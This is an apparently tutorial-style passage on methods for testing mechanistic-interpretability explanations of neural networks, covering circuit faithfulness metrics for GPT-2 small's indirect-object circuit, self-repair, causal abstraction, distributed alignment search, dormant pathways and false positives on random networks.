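To isolate the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This average preserves what all such sentences share, including the fact that a name comes next, and removes the information about which name occurred twice. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the whole network's:

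*F*(*C*) / *F*(*M*) = (3.56 − 0.46) / 3.56 = 3.10 / 3.56 ≈ 0.87

This is the published score of 87%. The loss looks bigger in probabilities, because a logit difference of 3.10 makes the right name about 22 times as probable as the wrong one, down from 35 times.

The fraction assumes that a network with everything ablated would score zero. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, measure this starting point and subtract it:

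*f* = (*F*(*C*) − *F*(∅)) / (*F*(*M*) − *F*(∅))

Here ∅ is the fully ablated network. If its logit difference were 0.5, say, the same circuit would score 2.60 / 3.06, or 85%.

In this test, "keeping only the circuit" meant ablating the other attention heads but leaving all the MLPs running. MLPs are the layers between the attention layers, and they process each token's list of numbers separately. When Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP after the first, the network could no longer do the task. The 87% therefore shows that 26 attention heads are nearly enough without the other heads, as long as the rest of the network is intact.

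A circuit can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary network that contains two identical subcircuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and gives the right answer if either works. Suppose the network also contains an idle unit, and that the network scores 1 when it gives the right answer and 0 when it doesn't.

| Proposed circuit | Score when only it is kept | Score when it is removed | Fault |
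|---|---|---|---|
| *C*₁ | 1 | 1 | Omits *C*₂ |
| *C*₁ and *C*₂ | 1 | 0 | None |
| *C*₁, *C*₂ and the idle unit | 1 | 0 | Includes an irrelevant part |

All three proposals are perfectly sufficient. Removal exposes the first one's fault, but it can't distinguish the second from the third.

### Completeness and minimality

Completeness requires the circuit and the network to remain alike when the same parts are missing from both. For every subset *K* of the circuit, this gap should be small:

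incompleteness(*K*) = |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)|

The two earlier tests are special cases of this formula. If *K* is empty, the formula compares the intact circuit with the intact network, which is the sufficiency test. If *K* is the whole circuit, it compares the fully ablated network with the network minus the circuit, which is the necessity test. Other subsets can reveal components outside the circuit that compensate when part of it is missing.

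Minimality requires every component *v* to contribute something. For each *v* there should be some set *K* of other circuit components that makes this difference large:

minimality(*v*) = |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*}))|

The set *K* accounts for redundancy. In the imaginary network, removing one part of *C*₁ has no effect while *C*₂ is working, so removing parts one at a time would make every part seem superfluous. If *K* = *C*₂ is removed first, removing any part of *C*₁ breaks the circuit.

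A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads produced only small gaps. They then built subsets one node at a time, always adding the node that increased the gap most, and found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the network's original logit difference (unrelated to the other 87%). The circuit is therefore incomplete, but nobody could tell why from the subsets, because they mixed heads from several groups. The circuit did better on minimality, since every head contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference, although some contributed hardly more than that.

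Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the whole network's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so a researcher who looked only at sufficiency would have chosen it. But it was the worse explanation, because it was much easier to prove incomplete. Random subsets were enough to reveal large gaps.

### How the score depends on the method

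Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same indirect-object circuit in other ways. They list six choices behind any ablation score: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or connections, what value to insert, at which token positions, whether to destroy or restore information, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices. On the indirect-object circuit, changing the method had these effects:

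| Change to the original method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Insert values from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position outside the circuit's heads, ignoring the positions it specifies | Lower |
| Compute the average from more sentences | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

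Some combinations gave scores below 0% or above 100%. The version that ablates connections at specific positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full network did.

The last row of the table concerns only arithmetic, namely whether to divide the averages or average the percentages. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or 137.5%. A percentage can become very large when the network's own logit difference is close to zero, and Miller and colleagues found sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points. An average of 87% can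 therefore include sentences on which the circuit's logit difference is far larger than the network's and others on which the circuit fails, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases too.

They also show that the correct circuit can depend on the inserted value, using a tiny transformer whose workings are known because a program called Tracr compiled its weights from a short piece of code, with no training. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every input. Replacing this connection's value with its value on another input therefore changes nothing, so by that test the connection isn't part of the circuit. Replacing the value with zero erases the positions and makes the calculation fail, so by that test it is. Both results are correct,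 because the first ablation tests whether the connection carries information that varies between inputs, while the second tests whether the calculation needs that information at all. Three automatic circuit-finding methods had appeared to fail on this network only because they used the first kind of ablation, while the reference circuit assumed the second. When the ablations matched, the versions of all three methods that scored connections recovered the circuit perfectly.

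The same applies to sentences about Mary and John. Zero ablation also destroys the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit has to include the heads that supply it. Replacing activations with their averages over sentences with other names preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. A sufficiency score is incomplete unless it is reported with the task the circuit still had to do after the ablation.

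The choice of metric can hide a component. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran GPT-2 small on sentences in which they had replaced the second "John" with "Mary", and restored one head at a time to its value on the original sentence. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. They detected both negative name movers when they measured logit difference, but only one when they measured probability. The probability of the original answer was only 0.03 on the altered sentences, so no head could lower it by more than that, and a head had to lower it by 0.027 to be detected. The missed head lowered it by 0.022.

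Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of corrupting the input, exchanging names and adding random noise to the numbers that encode the name. In normal sentences, the name movers directed 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise, they directed 26% to one name and 21% to the other, a split that normal sentences don't produce. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered all of the performance lost to exchanging names, but only about half of that lost to noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend exchanging names or similar words where possible, and measuring logit difference. The choice of which word to exchange also matters. Altering the first two names revealed all three name movers with almost every technique, while altering the second "John" missed most of them.

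### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, compensated for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two numbers. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through any later component. If nothing compensated, and no later component relied on the head, ablating it would lower the logit by exactly this amount. Self-repair is the difference:

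self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head's direct effect on a logit is 0.5, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This offsets three fifths of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of language models, using ordinary text instead of a single task. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the network compensated for the ablation, which is called self-repair. The compensation was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the network overcompensated and did better without the head. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation result by the same factor.

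Part of the compensation doesn't involve any backup component. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the sum of its components' outputs by a factor *S* that grows with the size of that sum. Ablating a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the new factor *S*′ is smaller too, and everything that remains is amplified. For a head in the last layer, with nothing else responding to the ablation, Rushing and Nanda derive

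change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S*′) · change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 · 10 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 drop. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Calling a component "necessary" can mean that the network normally uses it or that the network can't do without it. Self-repair makes the difference matter. The name movers supply most of the answer in an ordinary run, yet the network can do without them. To find out whether the network normally uses a component, researchers can measure its direct effect or ablate it together with its suspected backups. The set *K* in the minimality test allows for this joint ablation.

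### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from Tracr, so they were guaranteed to be correct. The others were the indirect-object circuit, a GPT-2 small circuit for naming a year later than a given one, and two circuits from very small transformers, one for induction and one for completing Python docstrings.

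Three of the tests are strict:

- *Equivalence*: on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the network as the reverse. The tests allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- *Independence*: after removal of the circuit, the remaining network's score on an input should be statistically unrelated to the original network's score.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random. To pass, a connection had to compare well with 90% of these additions.

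Both Tracr circuits passed every test, as they should. None of the other four passed equivalence. The indirect-object circuit came closest, outscoring the network on 24% of inputs, while the induction circuit did so on 3%. Of these four, only the induction circuit passed independence. It also passed minimality, which the two GPT-2 circuits failed. The paper reports the Python circuit as minimal in its main results but as not minimal in its appendix.

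A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test finds no problem, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real problems. The minimality test removes one connection at a time, so a backup connection can appear useless. Shi and colleagues found that about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's connections could be removed with little effect on how well the circuit matches the network. Some of these may be redundant in the same way as *C*₂, which would make them part of the mechanism.

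The more lenient tests compare each circuit with 100 random ones from the same network. The sufficiency test asks whether the proposed circuit, *C*, matches the network better than a random circuit *R* does. The partial-necessity test asks whether removing *C* does more damage than removing *R*. With *D*(*X*) as the average squared difference between the network's score and the score when only *X* runs, the two claims are

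*P*(*D*(*C*) < *D*(*R*)) ≥ 0.9

*P*(*D*(*M*∖*C*) > *D*(*M*∖*R*)) ≥ 0.9

Shi and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit did better than random circuits containing 90% of the whole network's connections, which is strong evidence that its heads are not an arbitrary selection. Removing it also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. But when they removed components by inserting values from altered sentences, removing either this circuit or the circuit for years did more damage than removing the entire network. This didn't happen when they inserted zeros. They conclude that the damage from removal can't establish a circuit's quality by itself.

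### Benchmarks for circuit-finding methods

Finding the indirect-object circuit took a lot of manual work. Many researchers now use algorithms that rank a network's connections by importance and keep the highest-ranked ones. Mueller and colleagues compared these algorithms on four kinds of task: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They used language models of up to 8 billion parameters, which matters because GPT-2 small scored no more than 10% on any task except indirect objects.

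The benchmark tests each ranking at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plots the fraction *f* against size. The area under this curve measures how well the circuits perform. The area between the curve and the line *f* = 1 measures how much their behavior differs from the network's, so 0 is best. A circuit that omits the negative name movers may have an *f* above 1, which improves the first score and worsens the second. If *f* stays at 0 until the circuits include half the connections and then rises steadily to 1, the ranking scores 0.75 on the second measure, which is about what random rankings scored.

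| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Fast estimate of patching, using averages | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Fast estimate, using paired inputs | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Refined estimate, using paired inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The fast methods estimate the effect of patching from how sensitive the output is to each activation. The refined version, which repeats this estimate at several steps between the two inputs, had the best average over the tasks. The best method scored only 0.18 on the harder science questions. Paired inputs have an advantage partly because the benchmark also uses them for its own ablations.

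The benchmark also includes a network that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit for identifying indirect objects, so they could check whether a method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. Patching each connection separately scored only 0.28, worse than guessing, although that method was nearly perfect by the other measure on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low score: the method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and effects measured one connection at a time may not predict what happens when many are missing.

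*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a later competition based on this benchmark. Such methods can produce circuits that pass sufficiency tests with very little human effort, but their output is a list of connections without an explanation of what any of them does.

### Causal relevance and causal role

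All four formulas depend only on which components are in the circuit. If Wang and colleagues had swapped the labels "S-inhibition head" and "duplicate-token head", every score would have stayed the same, including the 87%. Good scores are evidence that the selected components matter causally for the behavior, under a particular ablation and on a particular set of inputs, but different circuits can score equally well. Showing what the components do requires a further step, which Hu and colleagues call the move from causal relevance to causal role. They recommend stating what operation a component performs and working out which later values should and should not change after an intervention.

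According to the indirect-object circuit explanation, GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name. If so, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" in 23% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. This supports the proposed procedure but doesn't show which heads carry it out. The researchers also note that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

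They tested the heads' roles with other experiments. To check that name movers copy names, they calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also tested whether the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on the position of the first "John" or the name itself. Replacing these heads' outputs with values that indicated a different position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. With values from sentences with a different name in the same position, the effect was less than 8% as large. This is evidence that these heads pass on a position, which sufficiency and necessity scores could not have shown.

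## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

Wang and colleagues used a different experiment for each role they tested in the indirect-object circuit. A procedure that works for any algorithm is to change one of the algorithm's variables, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two still produce the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind this procedure.

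### Causal abstraction

The theory treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from the others. In the network, the variables are activations and the rules come from the weights. A map assigns non-overlapping groups of activations to the algorithm's variables, one group per variable, and translates each group's activations into a value of its variable. The map leaves out any remaining activations.

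The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening. For every intervention *I* that the map covers,

translate(network after *I*) = algorithm after translate(*I*)

In the small network with two hidden units, the map for the wiring rule matches *h*1 to "*a* or *b*" and *h*2 to "*a* and *b*". The earlier swap set *h*2 to 1 on input (1,0). It meets the condition because setting "*a* and *b*" to 1 in the rule gives the same values for both parts and the output as the swap gives in the network.

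The condition covers internal values as well as outputs, so it also detects the connection added from *h*1 to *h*2 in the altered network, even though that connection never affects the output.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons encode whether the first pair matches and four others encode whether the second does. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to replace the result of one comparison with its value on another input and 531,441 ways to replace both. They verified with code that the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

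### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, so researchers who study trained networks usually report a score. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on a base input, replace a group of activations with the values those activations take on a source input, and make the corresponding swap in the algorithm. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of these interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

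The small network has only 16 pairs of base and source inputs, so we can check them all, swapping *h*2 each time. In the rival rule, "(*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)", we match *h*2 to "*b* and not *a*". Each cell shows the network's output followed by the rival rule's prediction, with disagreements in bold.

| Base | Source (0,0) | Source (0,1) | Source (1,0) | Source (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
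| (0,0) | 0, 0 | **0, 1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (0,1) | **1, 0** | 1, 1 | **1, 0** | 0, 0 |
| (1,0) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | **0, 1** |
| (1,1) | **1, 0** | 1, 1 | **1, 0** | 0, 0 |

The wiring rule correctly predicts all 16 outcomes (100%), and the rival predicts 10 (62.5%). In the four pairs on the diagonal, the base and source inputs are the same, so the swap changes nothing and the score only measures accuracy on ordinary outputs. Both rules get all four right. On the 12 pairs with different inputs, the rival gets only six right.

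Even a score of 62.5% overstates how well the rival algorithm matches the network. Many swaps don't change this network's output, so predicting that swaps never have any effect gets 11 of the 16 right (68.75%). An interchange-intervention accuracy therefore needs a baseline, such as the score for predicting no change.

The rival also fails the exact definition even without a swap, because *h*2 is 0 on both (0,0) and (0,1), while "*b* and not *a*" is false on the first and true on the second.

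The accuracy counts only outputs, so it is a weaker test than the full definition. The wiring rule also scores 100% on the altered network, whichever hidden units we swap, even though the rule has the wrong connections.

### Finding the map by training

In the small network, each variable of the wiring rule has its own unit. In larger networks, a variable is often spread over many neurons, which also carry other variables. Geiger and colleagues give an example with a network that computes "*x*1 and *x*2" but stores its inputs at an angle of 20 degrees:

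*y*1 = 0.94 *x*1 + 0.34 *x*2

*y*2 = −0.34 *x*1 + 0.94 *x*2

The output unit undoes this rotation, adds the two results, and outputs 1 only if the sum is 2. Suppose the base is (0,1) and the source is (1,0). Replacing the base's *x*1 with the source's should turn the base into (1,1) and change the output to 1. If we swap *y*1 instead, the sum is about 1.77, so the output stays at 0. To make the right swap, we have to rotate the activations back, replace the first coordinate, and rotate them forward again.

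For a trained network, nobody knows the rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search* finds one by training. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many directions to reserve for each variable. For each of many pairs of inputs, the algorithm gives the output *y*\* that the network should produce after the swap. Training then adjusts the rotation, while the network's weights stay fixed, to reduce

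loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*\* after the swap)

where *p* is the probability the network gives to that output. Finally, the researcher measures interchange-intervention accuracy on pairs that were not part of the training.

Some of the same researchers had earlier trained a network on the shapes task. They could not tell from its weights whether it compared the pairs separately, but distributed alignment search found a rotation of its activations under which it did.

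Training selects the map that gives the algorithm the best score. When a researcher names *h*2 in advance, a failed swap counts against the algorithm. But when a search covers all possible rotations to find one that makes the swaps succeed, a high score may be partly due to the search. Success on new pairs shows that the map hasn't merely memorized its training pairs, but it doesn't show that the network uses the variable. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the variable may be present in a form the search couldn't find.

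### Maps that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation. A more flexible map can make even the rival rule succeed, if we add a third hidden unit, *h*3, that copies *a* and has no connection to the output. The network behaves as before, but its hidden layer now has a different state for each input. The map can translate those states like this:

| Input | *h*1, *h*2, *h*3 | *a* and not *b* | *b* and not *a* | Leftover |
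|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The leftover value distinguishes (0,0) from (1,1), so the map can also run backwards. If we put "*b* and not *a*" from source (0,1) into base (1,1), the translated state becomes 0, 1, 1. No input produces this state, so we can choose which hidden state it stands for. If we choose (1, 0, 2), the network outputs 1, as the rival predicts. The same source with base (1,0) gives 1, 1, 0, which we can assign to (1, 0, 3), and the output again matches the rival's prediction. All the other swaps lead to rows already in the table and also give the predicted output. The rival now scores 16 out of 16, although the network still computes its answer from "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*".

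Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is general. If the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, as far as interchange interventions can tell. The proof relies on four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
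- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The original small network violates the second assumption because (0,1) and (1,0) have the same hidden state. Adding *h*3 made these states different. Sutter and colleagues argue that large networks meet the assumptions at least approximately, and prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second one if their activations have unlimited precision.

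A theorem about what maps exist doesn't show that training can find them, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. Their flexible map was a neural network that can run backwards. They first used a version of the shapes task with lists of numbers instead of shapes. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network no longer kept the separate comparisons there in an accessible form. With the flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the type of map. The most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

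The next experiments tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on identifying indirect objects. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. The flexible map reached 100% on untrained models with random weights. It also worked, though less well, on the two smallest trained models, neither of which could do the task.

The map, rather than the network, accounts for these scores. Pairs in which the base and source are the same input show this. Swapping through an invertible map then changes nothing, so the network gives its ordinary answer, which is usually wrong if the network is untrained. Randomly drawn pairs rarely include such cases, so Sutter and colleagues compare swap accuracy with the network's accuracy without interventions. Anyone reporting such a result should do the same.

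The experiments also show that the problem has limits. The flexible map scored badly when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training. One of the three algorithms tested on the first task stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, and the researchers suspect that even the flexible map wasn't powerful enough for it. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs.

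### Dormant pathways

Rotations can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units and outputs its input *x*. The first unit copies *x* but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but the output unit adds twice its value. The third copies *x* and passes it to the output unit. With input 3, the hidden values are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 2·0 + 3 = 3.

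We now replace the base run's value along the direction that combines the first two units equally with the value from a run with input 5. The source differs from the base along this direction only because of the first unit, but the swap spreads the difference over both units. The hidden values become (4, 1, 3) and the output is 2·1 + 3 = 5. This is the output we would expect if the direction carried the input, but the swap produces it by turning on a unit that is normally off. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit causally disconnected and the second dormant.

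They concede that this example depends on how the network is described. If we rotate the axes so that the combined direction becomes one of them, that direction carries the whole signal. Of the other two axes, one is disconnected and the other is dormant. A researcher could therefore fairly say that the swap found a real pathway. In a large language model, a similar rotation would have to mix separate components, which gives a reason to prefer the description that keeps them separate.

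Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had found that an MLP between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in this MLP that carries the name's position, and another in the residual stream, the list of numbers that all layers read from and add to. They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct and wrong names. At a 100% reduction, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name tends to have the higher logit.

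| Location | Patch everything | Patch the trained direction | Same, without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching a single trained direction in the MLP has a large effect, although patching the entire MLP slightly helps the network give the right answer. This happens because the MLP has 3,072 internal activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions can't affect anything later. Much of the trained direction lies in those dimensions. Removing that part, which has no effect by itself, eliminates most of the patch's effect.

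The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the name movers can't read, and the effect hardly changed. The direction was also similar to the one to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 typically for two random directions. Distributed alignment search can therefore find a variable the network uses, but we can't determine from its score alone whether it has.

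Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion for facts. Patching one direction in an MLP could make GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. Earlier researchers had found that model editing, which changes weights to overwrite a fact, works even in layers where the fact didn't seem to be stored. Dormant pathways could explain this, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where a network stores a fact.

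### Limits on the map

An obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only rotations, and their results give this some support. As the largest Pythia model learned the indirect-object task, rotations fitted it better and better, whereas the most flexible map fitted it almost perfectly from the start. But they say they can't formally justify restricting the map to rotations, and even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so a rotation may also perform part of the algorithm itself.

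Rotations don't always expose a wrong rule either. In the small network with the idle unit *h*3, the difference *h*1 − *h*3 equals "*b* and not *a*" on every input. When we swap values along that direction, the rival rule predicts the output correctly for 14 of the 16 source-base pairs. It fails only when the source is (0,1) and the base is (0,0) or (1,1). In those two cases, half the change goes into *h*3, where it has no effect, and the half that goes into *h*1 is too small to reach the output unit's threshold.

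Shortly before Sutter and colleagues published their theorem, Geiger and colleagues had rejected a general restriction to linear maps. They point to simple recurrent networks that appear to store information in layers, like an onion, which a rotation can't separate. They treat any way of dividing a network into features as a hypothesis that experiments can confirm or refute. Their example is a good reason not to assume that networks are linear, but the problem remains that an unrestricted map can adapt to any result of the swaps. For the hypothesis to be refutable, a researcher has to decide which maps to allow before training one, and base that decision on evidence other than the swaps.

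Testing on new kinds of input is another safeguard. It exposed the flexible maps, which failed on unfamiliar names, but not the misleading MLP direction, which Makelov and colleagues tested on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. To detect a dormant pathway, a researcher has to patch the whole component, remove the disconnected part of the direction, and check how much the remaining part varies in normal use. Comparing the result with one from random weights also helps. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

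Geiger and colleagues also distinguish controlling a network from explaining it. Adding a vector to the activations may push them into states that no input produces, so a researcher may learn how to steer the network without learning how it normally works. Interchange interventions are meant to avoid this by using only values from real inputs. However, as dormant pathways show, a real value from one input can still produce an abnormal state when combined with the activations of another.

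### Checking every step in both directions

Interchange-intervention accuracy leaves the algorithm's internal steps largely unchecked. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four axioms to check them. The paper divides the network and the algorithm into the same number of steps and uses two translations between them. One, *α*, turns activations into the algorithm's symbols, much as a probe does, and the other, *γ*, turns symbols back into activations.

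| Axiom | What the researcher does | What the result should match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | Runs the algorithm up to a given step | The network's translated state at that step |
| 2. Component equivalence | Translates the network's state before a step and lets the algorithm do that step | The network's translated state after the step |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | Runs the algorithm up to a given step, translates back, and lets the network finish | The network's normal output |
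| 4. Component replaceability | Lets the algorithm do one step in the middle of the network's run | The network's normal output |

Each axiom holds with error rate *ε* if its two sides differ on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs. The whole sequence needs testing as well as the single steps, because errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole sequence could be wrong on as many as 50%.

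Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer they had trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a list of ten clauses, such as "*x*0 or not *x*1", with up to five variables. The task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause, and the network was right on 99.76% of test formulas. Their proposed algorithm is brute force. The first layer groups the symbols into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that are true under particular assignments of the variables (there are 32 possible assignments). If any of these neurons is active, the network classifies the formula as satisfiable.

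The network's first step matched the algorithm's almost perfectly. Translating the network's activations gave the right clauses for every test formula, if order within a clause was ignored. Replacing this step with the algorithm's version changed the network's answer on up to 4.2% of formulas.

For the 34 neurons, Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions. In the simple one, a neuron is active if the formula is true under at least one assignment on its list. The other uses decision trees, which also allow an assignment to make a neuron less active. These are the error rates, given as upper limits at 95% confidence:

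| Test | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron states (axioms 1 and 2) | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final answer after replacement (axioms 3 and 4) | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple lists predict what the neurons do less accurately but preserve the final answer better, so a researcher who looked only at outputs would choose them. This is the study's best evidence for testing internal values directly.

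The low error rates for the final answer depended on boosting the active neurons. The algorithm treats a neuron as active if its value is above 0.5, but Palumbo and colleagues set active neurons to 2 when translating back to neuron values. Without this boost, the replacement changed up to 13.5% of answers with the simple lists and 24.9% with the decision trees. Describing the neurons as "on" or "off" evidently leaves out something about how strongly they respond.

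The other test case was the network that uses angles to add numbers modulo 113. Its algorithm uses continuous numbers, which rarely match exactly, so Palumbo and colleagues had to decide which values to count as equal. For the middle step, they counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed, and the explanation passed with no errors. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the middle step failed on every input. The more lenient rule makes a test of internal values nearly another test of outputs, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the first two axioms less able to check internal behavior.

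Flexible maps are a problem for the axioms too, because researchers choose or train *α* and *γ*. In the small network with the idle unit, the rival rule satisfies all four axioms without error, using only linear translations. We read "*a* and not *b*" off as *h*3 − *h*2 and "*b* and not *a*" as *h*1 − *h*3. To translate back, we set *h*1 to their sum, *h*2 to 0 and *h*3 to "*a* and not *b*". The network then gives the right output for every input, although the rule doesn't describe how the network works. Swapping *h*2 between inputs would expose the mistake, because it creates combinations of values that never occur on ordinary inputs. The axioms don't test these combinations, so they can't replace interchange interventions.

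Palumbo and colleagues regard the four axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and they sketch two stricter ones. The stronger requires a way to compile the algorithm into a network with exactly the same structure and weights as the original. A straightforward compilation of the rival would fail because it would have a hidden unit for each half of the rule. They didn't test either of the stricter axioms, which they consider hard to establish in practice.

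## False positives and rival explanations

The rival rule for the small network is false, but it satisfies all four of Palumbo and colleagues' axioms. The wiring rule would also satisfy them, so passing is no reason to prefer the rival rule.

We can ask whether a supporting result would have appeared even if the explanation were false. Suppose an explanation starts with a 50% chance of being true, and true explanations pass a test 95% of the time. If false ones pass 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95%. If false ones pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

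A false explanation may pass its tests because the method produces convincing results on any network, even one that has learned nothing. Researchers check for this by repeating the analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism. A false explanation may also pass because the tests can't distinguish it from the true one, so researchers also have to look for other explanations that pass the same tests.

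### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon that appeared to respond to photographs because they ran many statistical tests and deliberately didn't correct for the number. A scan measures thousands of small volumes, and if 10,000 of them are tested at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 will pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. Several principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of sentences it hadn't seen during training.

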